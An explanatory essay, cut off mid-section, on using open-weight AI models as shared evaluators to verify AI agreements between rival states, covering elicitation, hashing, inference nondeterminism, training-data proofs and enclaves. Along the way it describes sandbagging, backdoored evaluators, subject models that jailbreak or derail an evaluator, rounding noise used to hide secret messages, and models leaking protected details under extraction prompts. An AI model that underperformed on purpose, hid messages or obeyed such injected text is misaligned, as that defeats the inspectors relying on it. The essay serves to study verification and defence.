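# Open-weight AI models as shared evaluators for verifying international AI agreements

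## What an AI evaluator would do for international inspectors

In arms control, an AI evaluator is an AI model that tests another AI model on behalf of inspectors. No treaty uses one yet. The idea comes from research on verification, which is how states that have signed an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that without verification, states can lose deals that both sides want because neither can rely on the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Towards the end of the Cold War, new ways of checking missiles gave negotiators more options, and one result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

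An AI model is harder to inspect than a missile. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds) has the model. Harack and colleagues call the general difficulty the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance is also what the state believes will make it less secure. The inspectors also have to keep their test questions secret, because if the inspected state (the party whose models, data or computers are under examination) can read them in advance, it can prepare its model for them. The result has to convince both sides even though each is withholding information from the other.

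Inspectors cannot solve this problem by testing the models that the other side offers to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests would miss every model a state runs privately, and that a dishonest state might recognise the test questions and fake the answers.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each fear that the other will release an AI system able to break into their power grid or ministries. They agree that neither will deploy a model above a set level of cyber-attack ability. A model exceeds that level if it can take control of a defended practice network without human help. Before A deploys its newest model, an AI agent (a model that chooses its own next steps and uses software tools) must test it in a way that B trusts. The same applies to B's newest model. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can verify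 that a model scores below a threshold and still need another analysis to tell whether the threshold deals with the danger.

### The models involved

A's new model, which is being tested for compliance, is the subject model, and the agent that runs or grades the test is the evaluator model. Most of the evaluator's work would be elicitation, or getting the subject model to show the most it can do. A model that fails to break into the network at first may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools, more tries or a little extra training (fine-tuning). One success is enough to prove that the model exceeds the limit, but even a hundred failures can't rule that out, because a better method might still succeed.

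That asymmetry matters because A wants its model to look weak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists several reasons testers may miss a model's full ability. They may lack time or access, or the technique that would unlock the ability may not exist yet. The developer, or even the model, may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

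Where the evaluator model comes from also matters. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, or not at all. If A tested B's system with its own closed model, B would have to take A's word for what the evaluator was. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so A and B could hold identical copies, though usually without the data that went into it. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study how its makers produced it.

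### Fixed software, human auditors or AI auditors

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, compare different ways of running the technical tests. The simplest is a hard-coded test, a program in which all the analysis is specified in advance. For A and B, that might be a few hundred hacking exercises and a marking script, and both sides could agree on every line beforehand. But the test's developers would have to anticipate everything it needs to detect. A script that only records a failure, for example, would miss that the subject model had nearly succeeded and failed because of a misconfigured tool. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by requiring the inspected state to present its material in a prescribed format. They design their own technical protocols for hard-coded tests, on the cautious assumption that nothing better may be available.

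Fixed tests would also become outdated. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 largely still hold, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. They add that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present.

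Human auditors can use their judgement to design each test around the result of the last. But every intermediate result they see is information leaving the inspected state, because they remember it. A specialist from B who spent a month watching A's model attack networks would learn a lot about the model, and possibly some new attacks.

Baker and colleagues describe a range of options for how much auditors learn. Auditors could receive only a yes or no, as much information as they ask for, or a limited amount set by the parties, perhaps enough to identify which part of a declaration deserves a closer look. The parties could also physically isolate auditors who volunteer for it. Recruitment may also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on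 the most advanced AI.

The appeal of an AI auditor is that it could iterate as a human auditor does, and its operators could then wipe its memory. Wiping its memory doesn't stop the agent from sending out information while it is still working, so the scheme also needs sealed hardware and a very narrow channel for results. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work, and they expected logistical and cybersecurity problems in deploying them.

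Doubts about an AI evaluator's capability have become outdated faster than doubts about its reliability. By November 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, was describing AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in March 2026 describes AI capabilities as still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A more capable AI evaluator helps with that only if someone can first establish that its own verdicts are sound.

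### The Evaluations Bot

Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, had already named the AI auditor an "Evaluations Bot" in their long catalogue of verification mechanisms. They observe that a serious test may require repeated experiments on the subject model, including fine-tuning, with direct access to its weights so that nobody can tamper with the process. Few states would grant that access to people working for a foreign government, but they might grant it to a machine that both sides had helped to design.

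The bot would work in what Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data center, a computing site that both parties believe will leak neither the model nor the tests. In the case of A and B, the sequence might run like this:

1. A delivers its model to the site, and the site computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights and the code that runs them. B can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model that A deploys, which guards against A submitting a weaker one.
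2. The bot sets the subject model loose on the practice network, reads the logs, rewrites the instructions, fine-tunes the model and tries again. Scher and Thiergart's term for this is dynamic red-teaming: attacking a system to find its worst behaviour, and adapting to what turns up.
3. One result leaves the site, "above the line" or "below the line", and the operators erase everything else.

They describe such a test as zero-knowledge, a cryptographic term for a proof that reveals only whether a claim is true. They acknowledge using the term loosely. No theorem would guarantee that the Evaluations Bot revealed nothing else. That would depend on the security of the site and on the bot behaving as its designers intended.

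Scher and Thiergart argue that if both states designed and built the evaluator together, they could trust that it was competent and contained no backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal, and it could make the evaluator leak secrets. The proposal therefore depends on whether such systems can be made "competent, trustworthy, and robust to adversaries".

These conditions are in tension. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy. In the cyber example, an agent that can draw the most hacking skill out of a leading model probably has plenty of its own, and it would be running next to a rival's most valuable file. The evaluator also has to read what the subject model writes, so A could train its model to produce text that derails the evaluator, much as users "jailbreak" a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Scher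 and Thiergart say that models will need better resistance to jailbreaks before the approach can work. In November 2024 they rated the wider family of such systems as moderately feasible and estimated that they were one to four years away, which would be late 2028 at the latest.

Joint design would be demanding, because states that refuse to show each other their weights would have to build a strong model together, and each would learn something about how the other trains. Using an existing open-weight model would avoid this. But it would also remove the reason for trust that Scher and Thiergart gave, since at least one of the two states, and quite possibly both, would not have helped make the model. The case for using a published model therefore depends on whether examining and running it can make up for not having taken part in its development.

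### Who would run it

Past treaties suggest who would use the evaluator. The Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements covers 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts these mechanisms by who does the inspecting. It counts 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 from the same 99 mechanisms.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
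|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| A body that the treaty created, or an existing outside body | 5% | 47% |

The INF Treaty is the classic example of bilateral inspection. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is multilateral, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, two states can manage mutual inspection, but multilateral agreements use a neutral secretariat because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and because governments find it harder to dismiss a secretariat's findings as political.

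If A and B inspected each other, as is usual in bilateral agreements, each state's inspectors would run the evaluator on the other's model. Each state would be letting its adversary's software into the place where it keeps its weights, so it would want to know exactly what that software was. A closed evaluator looks worst in this setting. Baker and colleagues expect inspected states to trust a third party more readily, since it has less reason to steal information or sabotage equipment, but they expect it to take longer to set up and to lack the intelligence services of a major state. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

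A treaty with many members would more likely have a secretariat run the evaluator. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, has about 100 inspectors. A body of that size is unlikely to train a leading AI model, so it would have to adopt an existing one. If that model were closed, the whole regime would depend on one company and the government with authority over it.

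Even an agreement between two states may need a neutral operator to handle accusations. The database includes 13 mechanisms that provide for challenge verification, in which one party demands a check because it suspects a violation. Nine of them belong to institutional bodies, though such bodies account for only 21% of all mechanisms. The sample is small, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator.

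### Where the politics stand in late 2026

Governments and companies are discussing tests, but much less who would run them in a rival state. Amodei's November essay outlines US legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier, but it rejects a general pause. The embedded evaluators are people with the same kind of access as employees, which suits a domestic regulator better than a rival state. An earlier essay, from September, urged the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and Amodei notes that the White House has since moved to set up an incident hotline with Beijing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation in Congress has largely stalled,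 but that could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposes using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four planned guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and Burnham is offering other countries the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute.

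The Institute for Progress (IFP) goes further towards inspection between rivals. It recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. This work would need to start well before any treaty. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

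## What public weights let every party check

The argument for using a published model as the evaluator, instead of having A and B build one together, has five premises.

The parties all hold the same file when a model's weights are public. If the model were closed, they would have to send questions to a company's service, and the company could change the model at any time. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The withdrawal was sensible, but it would have ruined any unfinished comparison of two countries' models that used GPT-4o as the judge.

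A and B can run the model on their own computers, so the questions they put to it stay private, whereas the owner of a closed model could read them. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A and B would have the computing power and expertise, but a small member of a multilateral treaty might need to borrow them.

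Each party can test the evaluator as much as it likes. B could build a hundred practice models whose hacking ability it already knows, train some of them to underperform, and count how often the evaluator is right. A could do the same with its own practice models without showing them to B. Some of this is possible with a closed model too. According to *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, researchers can prompt a model without its weights, but they mostly need the weights to fine-tune it or study its internals, because closed services allow little of either.

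Owners also limit what closed models will do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none. The lack of refusals makes misuse harder to prevent, but a model that keeps refusing hacking tasks can't serve as an evaluator when the evaluation requires guiding another model through them.

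They can look inside it. Every weight is readable, and so is every intermediate result as the model works through an input.

The parties can keep the model if relations break down. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that anyone can copy public weights and pass them on indefinitely, and Tse and colleagues add that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Both treat this as a danger, since nobody can recall a harmful model. For a treaty it is mostly an advantage, because B could still rerun last year's tests if A cut off all contact. But a flaw discovered later stays in every copy until the parties agree on a replacement.

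It is easy to slide from these premises to the idea that public weights make a model transparent. They provide some kinds of access and not others:

| What a party might want | Do public weights provide it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| To have the file | Yes | A hash, to confirm that the copies match |
| To reproduce its outputs | Mostly | Matching or recorded software, chips and settings |
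| To examine its internals | Yes | Enough computing power and skill |
| To understand its internals | No | Research methods that do not yet exist in reliable form |
| To reproduce its training | No | The training data, the training code and a very large computer |

People often confuse examining an evaluator with understanding it. A researcher can list the internal values that rise when the evaluator processes a particular log file, but nobody can yet use such a list to reliably predict how the evaluator will treat new logs.

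### Comparing copies with a hash

The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. If one weight in the file changes, the whole string changes. Officials from A and B could each hash their own download and compare the 64 characters by phone.

Comparing hashes also protects the parties against the model's maker. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the maker couldn't give one party a clean copy and another a doctored copy with a matching hash. People can now construct such files for older functions such as MD5, which is a reason for a treaty to name its hash function and say how the parties would replace it.

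A hash covers only the bytes that go into it. Developers often publish one model in several numerical formats, some of which round the weights more coarsely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and each format has a different hash. The model's behaviour also depends on files other than the weights, including the template that wraps each question in standing instructions. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a round of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of answers differed between chips that would otherwise have produced the same answers. A and B would therefore want to hash the whole package, including the template and software, and fix the date.

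Matching hashes don't prove which file a computer in the other country is running, a problem that sealed hardware would have to solve. They also don't show that the file is safe, because copies of a model with a backdoor have matching hashes too.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

Copies of a model with matching hashes often give different answers to the same question, even if the software always picks the highest-scoring next word instead of choosing at random.

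The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, and adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. Hence:

- (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0
- 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

A large language model does billions of additions for each word it produces. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, divides these additions among many small units and then combines the partial sums. Because the chip rounds as it adds, the order of the additions can change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles at once. A model's answer can therefore change because other people are using the same machine.

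The errors are usually far smaller than in the example. But when two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier measurements across 12 combinations of hardware and settings. The outputs of models that reason at length before answering diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%.

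Suppose the evaluator rates A's model "below the line" from its logs, but B's inspectors rerun it on the same logs and get "above the line". A can blame rounding, and B can't show otherwise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, written at MIRI with rival states in mind, adds that the noise could hide messages. If inspectors must tolerate small unexplained differences in the output, a dishonest operator can choose those differences to encode secret information.

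One remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the software running a trained model adds the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are present. The US company Thinking Machines Lab published software for this in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it gave identical results in 1,000 repeated runs of a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, but the chips processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things, since Cooper and colleagues describe the 20% as the slowdown in matrix multiplication alone. The slowdown seems to be shrinking. Cankaya reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant software for its V4 models and claims minimal overhead.

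*LLM-42* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary, because each position in an answer only needs its sums done in the same order every time. Its system generates text quickly, checks it against a fixed procedure and goes back if the two differ. *BlockLock* (2026) offers bit-identical results for a fixed combination of hardware, software and numerical precision.

These methods would suit two inspectors at one site. They help less if states A and B each want to rerun the evaluator at home, because they may not have the same chips. US export controls already limit which chips China can buy.

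#### Agreement across different chips

Cankaya proposes leaving the software unchanged and recording the conditions of each run. In tests on rented NVIDIA GPUs, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip model, software versions, weight format, division of work between chips and batch size were the same. The results did not depend on which individual chip did the work or which of two cloud companies owned it. Of the models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results when runs were repeated. Cankaya traced the differences to a routine that adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive, and found that such routines have become rare.

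With those conditions on record, B doesn't need A's chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For one block of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the program's results matched the GPU's in all 71 million values Cankaya compared.

Cooper and colleagues instead make different chips produce the same results. Their software fixes the order in which numbers are added according to the size of the calculation, whatever the hardware. An A100, an L40S and an H100 produced identical bits in all seven test calculations, while the best earlier method did not produce identical bits on all three chips in any of them. The new software was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than that method. It covers the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, but the results of the remaining steps could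 still differ between chips.

So the problem looks solvable, but nobody has shown a solution for a leading model running on two countries' hardware, which is the case that matters here. Both projects used only NVIDIA chips, not Chinese-made ones. Cankaya's imitation program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each token. Most of today's leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

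An inspector doesn't have to recompute every record. If a fraction p of records is false and the inspector recomputes k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching one. Cankaya was considering the monitoring of whole data centres, where a cheat has to falsify many records to gain much. In an evaluation, however, a single doctored record might decide the verdict, so B would probably want to recompute the entire run. The two sides would also need to record everything the practice network sent back to the evaluator, because an agent that gets a slower or different reply may take a different next step.

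Even if both sides got identical results, this would show only that they had run the same evaluator on the same material. If the evaluator's judgement is bad, both sides will get the same bad verdict.

### What the weights leave out

B's government will want to know what data the evaluator was trained on. Its maker may have included thousands of examples in which models from the maker's own country pass their tests, or the practice network may have been in the training data, so that the evaluator has already learned the solution. B could search the data for such problems if it had access, but with only the weights it has to guess at them from the evaluator's behaviour.

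Most developers don't release their training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included this description. The definition doesn't require developers to release the data itself, so even a release that met it might not let B inspect the data.

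Fully open models exist. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code (the model is Apertus, from 2025). The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does the same with its OLMo series. Neither can be among Mozilla's sixteen, given what Mozilla found missing from all of them, which suggests that they aren't among the leading models. Apertus had 70 billion weights at launch and the largest OLMo 3 model had 32 billion, while some open-weight models have a trillion. At present, if A and B wanted to inspect a model's training, they would have to use a smaller model instead of a leading one.

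Many developers also train their models partly on the output of other models, so a model's history may involve several companies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more demanding model card, the information sheet that accompanies a release. Developers would have to say, for instance, whether they retested the model's safety after training it on synthetic data or another model's answers. This would help honest developers be clear, but a treaty also has to account for developers who give false information.

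### Proving what a model learned from

A developer could publish a clean set of data and train on a different one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, explains why it is unworkable for rivals to check for this by repeating the training and seeing if the same weights come out. The developer would probably refuse to hand over its data and weights, and it might be able to invent a false training history that ends at exactly the right weights.

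The proposal describes a check from earlier research that takes less computation. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights. An inspector later picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the training between them, and checks whether this turns the earlier snapshot into the later one. The developer has to be ready for a check on any segment, even though the inspector repeats only a few.

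*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. The paper proposes that the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, so that it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. The verifier then uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. If the developer claims that a document was in the training data at some point, the model from around that point should fit that document unusually well. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from earlier research.

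For a shared evaluator, evidence that something was absent from the training data is more useful than evidence that some document was included. B wants to know that nobody added ten thousand examples of treating A leniently, and has little need for proof that the model was trained on an encyclopedia. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a successor from September, says that statistical methods can usually establish only that data was used, and aims to prove that given data was not. It describes the cryptographic alternatives as computationally demanding and says some work only on tiny models.

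B would still have to say what data it was worried about. It can ask for proof that a particular file was not used, but it can't ask about examples it hasn't thought of, which are the most dangerous. Baker and colleagues also list detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-running as an open research problem.

Only the developer can produce snapshots and a committed seed, and only during training. If the developer of an existing open-weight model kept no such record, B can't create one now. These methods are therefore more promising for a future evaluator, whose developer knows from the start that governments will want evidence, than for any model A and B could download today.

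### Whether anyone has looked

A common defence of open models is that anyone is allowed to audit them, but those audits may not happen. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper from May 2026 by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, reviewed evaluation practice for 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none.

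The paper's four criteria for "proportional evaluation", PE1 to PE4, measure whether a model's testing took account of the risks distinctive to open weights, which methods designed for closed models tend to miss. They assess the testing, not the model itself. Failing all four therefore doesn't mean that a model family is unsafe or has something hidden in it, and a family that passes might still be a poor judge of other models.

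Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, and colleagues report a similar shortage of tampering tests, in which testers retrain or alter a model to see how dangerous it can become. Reports on most leading open-weight models include none. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for finding out whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss highly dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking, but did not assess the model overall.

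Governments could fill the gap, but Tech Policy Press reports that the US programme for voluntary safety reviews apparently leaves out open-weight models. Developers sometimes arrange reviews themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how selected security partners tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights.

*2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Orallo, Romero and colleagues, 2026) describes the case closest to A and B's situation. On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Because the weights were public, CAISI could test the model without an invitation. The model did well on the tests that DeepSeek had reported and less well on a set that CAISI had chosen in advance and kept secret. One state was using secret questions to check another's claims about a model, which is much of what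 a treaty would require. But CAISI was measuring the model's ability, and it would be harder to find out whether the same model could be trusted to judge an American one.

The thin record of these tests should count against open weights less than it might seem, because most users of an open model want a cheap assistant and have little reason to run them. A government about to run a model alongside its most valuable file would have a strong motive to examine it, and the money to do so. A and B can't assume a model is safe because it has been public for a year without complaints. They would have to examine it themselves, which public weights make possible.

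### How nuclear inspectors handled untrusted equipment

Arms control has dealt with a similar problem in radiation detectors. Inspectors can check that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring the radiation it gives off, but a detailed reading would reveal how the warhead is built. The host needs to be sure that the detector leaks nothing, while the inspectors need to be sure that its results are accurate. Each side has reason to distrust a detector supplied by the other, because the inspectors' could contain a hidden recorder and the host's could be rigged to pass every container.

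The usual protection against leaks is an information barrier, a combination of electronics and procedures between the detector and the people. It shows them only the answer to an agreed question, typically as a red or green light. One such question was whether a container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on these systems from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into routine use. An AI test site would follow the same principle by releasing only "above the line" or "below the line".

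Developing the device jointly addresses the question of who supplies it. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together, so neither had to accept equipment it hadn't helped design. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser instead tried to make the device extremely simple. They built an information barrier with the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

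Inspectors can also choose at random among duplicates. If the host builds ten detectors, for example, the inspectors draw one for the measurement and take the other nine to their laboratory to dismantle. If the host rigged a single detector, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors use it and never find out. If it rigged two or more, the inspectors dismantle at least one of them. The host keeps the detector that took the measurement, in case it retains some trace of the secret.

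Drawing lots is much less useful for weights than for detectors, which can differ from one another. Files with the same hash are identical, so anything the maker planted is in all of them. Drawing lots would still be useful for choosing the computers that run the evaluator. To apply it to the model, A and B would have to draw from several models by different developers, and even those might share a fault if one had been trained on another's output.

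Inspectors can't check a model by taking it apart either. When they dismantle a detector, they can compare it with an agreed design, and they know what each component is for. A model's weights have no such design, because training sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose one by one. A rough equivalent of using the old processor is to pick a model published before anyone suggested it for inspections. But an older model would be weaker, and a maker who wanted to influence its users in general would still have had a motive to tamper with it.

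A warhead also emits the same radiation whoever measures it, but party A can train its model to write text that misleads the evaluator. This problem did not arise for an information barrier that runs one fixed test on plutonium.

The closest match to a jointly built detector would be a fully open model that A and B each retrain from the published data, on their own computers, before comparing hashes. Both would know where every weight came from, and both could search the data for anything suspicious. Training would have to produce exactly the same weights each time, which is harder than getting a model to repeat its answers. Cankaya notes that training software is more likely than software for running models to add numbers in an unpredictable order, though predictable alternatives exist and leading developers already prefer them. Each state would also pay the full cost of training a model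 that, for now, would be well behind the best.

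## Running a shared evaluator on secret evidence

The public model that A and B choose will have to work on secret material. A is hiding its model's weights from B, and B is hiding its hacking exercises from A. The traditional solution is a trusted third party who sees both secrets and announces only the conclusion, as auditors do for companies. But rival states have few candidates they would both accept, and anyone who did the job would remember what they saw.

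In principle, cryptography can replace the third party. In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. The methods that grew out of it, known as secure multi-party computation, turn the question into a circuit of simple logical steps. The parties work through the circuit on scrambled values and can unscramble only the answer.

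A circuit for comparing two numbers is small, but nobody knows how to write one for a question like "did this model fail because it lacks the skill, or because of a misconfigured tool?" The parties could use the evaluator model itself as the circuit, since it consists of arithmetic, but that would be far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion weights this way. At that rate, an evaluator that wrote a million tokens of commands and notes would need about nine and a half years, and some open-weight models have over a hundred times as many weights.

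### A model in place of the third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the third party's job to a model. In its "Trusted Capable Model Environment", the parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer a fixed question only with "YES" or "NO", while the regulator never sees the code.

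Such an environment has to be stateless, meaning the model retains nothing from one job to the next. Otherwise an evaluator that has read A's logs could reveal something about them when it later tests B's model. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so an agent would carry information between jobs mainly through its working memory, its disks and the notes it writes for itself.

The environment also has to restrict data to agreed routes in and out, and let every party verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in use. Finally, the model has to be trustworthy and capable enough for the task.

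In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues considered all three properties only partly achievable. They also accepted that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, where privacy rests on mathematical proof. Ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model has correctly answered a question written in it.

They tried one problem with an exact answer, asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether proposed colourings of a thousand random graphs were valid, and it was right 35% of the time. The model is long obsolete, but it wrote correct checking programs more often than it gave correct verdicts, which is still a useful hint for A and B. Where a question has an exact answer, such as whether the subject model reached a certain file on the practice network, the evaluator should write a program that both sides can read and rerun.

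### Sealing the machine

The usual way to build such an environment is with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents and can prove which code it ran. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the parts. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory with keys that no software can read, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. As it starts up, it hashes each piece of software it loads. It then signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and this signed statement is an attestation:

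attestation = Sign(hash of the software, nonce)

The nonce is a random number that the checking party has just chosen, so the operator can't replay an old attestation. B would check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compare the hash with one it computed itself.

B can do that only if it has the software and the weights. Shumailov and colleagues observe that using enclaves in practice restricts the parties to open models and open-source software, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or impossible. If the evaluator were closed, B would learn the hash of the file the chip had loaded but could not tell what the file was.

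Duddu and He built the first working version of the idea, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The enclave signs hashes of the model, the private input and each answer, so a party can later prove that this model gave this answer to this input. Signing added less than 0.2% to the running time.

Duddu and He also found that sealing the machine doesn't stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers. When they wrote questions designed to extract protected details, the models revealed them in 49% to 100% of answers. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. Leaks fell to 4% or less. The check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite another 29.4, compared with two or three seconds for the answer itself.

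Those leak rates count only items that an automatic tool marked as sensitive, such as names, places, dates and phone numbers. A would worry more about leaking an unusual training method, which the tool wouldn't mark. A and B can avoid most of this problem by not letting the evaluator write to anyone outside the box.

### The auditor in a box

A prototype released in 2026, the "auditor in a box", puts an open-weight model inside an enclave and gives it a job that both parties have signed. For A and B, it would work like this:

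1. The two sides agree on a plan. One drafts it and the other edits it, as with a contract. The plan lists every input, every step and every output, and each step is either ordinary code or a call to a named model with an exact prompt. Here the inputs are A's model and B's exercises, and the output is "above the line" or "below the line".
2. Both sign the plan and each step in it. Neither can change a prompt afterwards without the other's signature.
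3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that the hash matches the code it reviewed. Neither sends any secrets before this.
4. A encrypts its weights and B encrypts its exercises, using a public key whose private counterpart exists only inside the enclave.
5. The models run. In one of the prototype's sample plans, a model first checks that the submitted question is within the agreed scope, and nothing else runs if it isn't. A would want this in case B submitted an "exercise" that told the evaluator to describe A's weights. The evaluator then runs the hacking test.
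6. Ordinary code, with no model involved, discards everything except the permitted words and releases the verdict to both sides.

The prototype runs its sample plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but these plans are small jobs, such as screening chat messages. A and B would find it harder to agree on a hacking test that lasts for days, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. They could sign the agent's instructions, tools and time limit, but not its steps.

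### Counting what can leak

The last step makes it possible to calculate how much information can leave the box. If each of n runs has k possible outputs, the outputs can carry at most n × log₂(k) bits. A weekly verdict of "above" or "below" can therefore carry at most 52 × log₂(2), or 52 bits a year, enough for six characters of text. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 150 billion years, even if the evaluator used every verdict to do so.

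Small concessions raise the limit:

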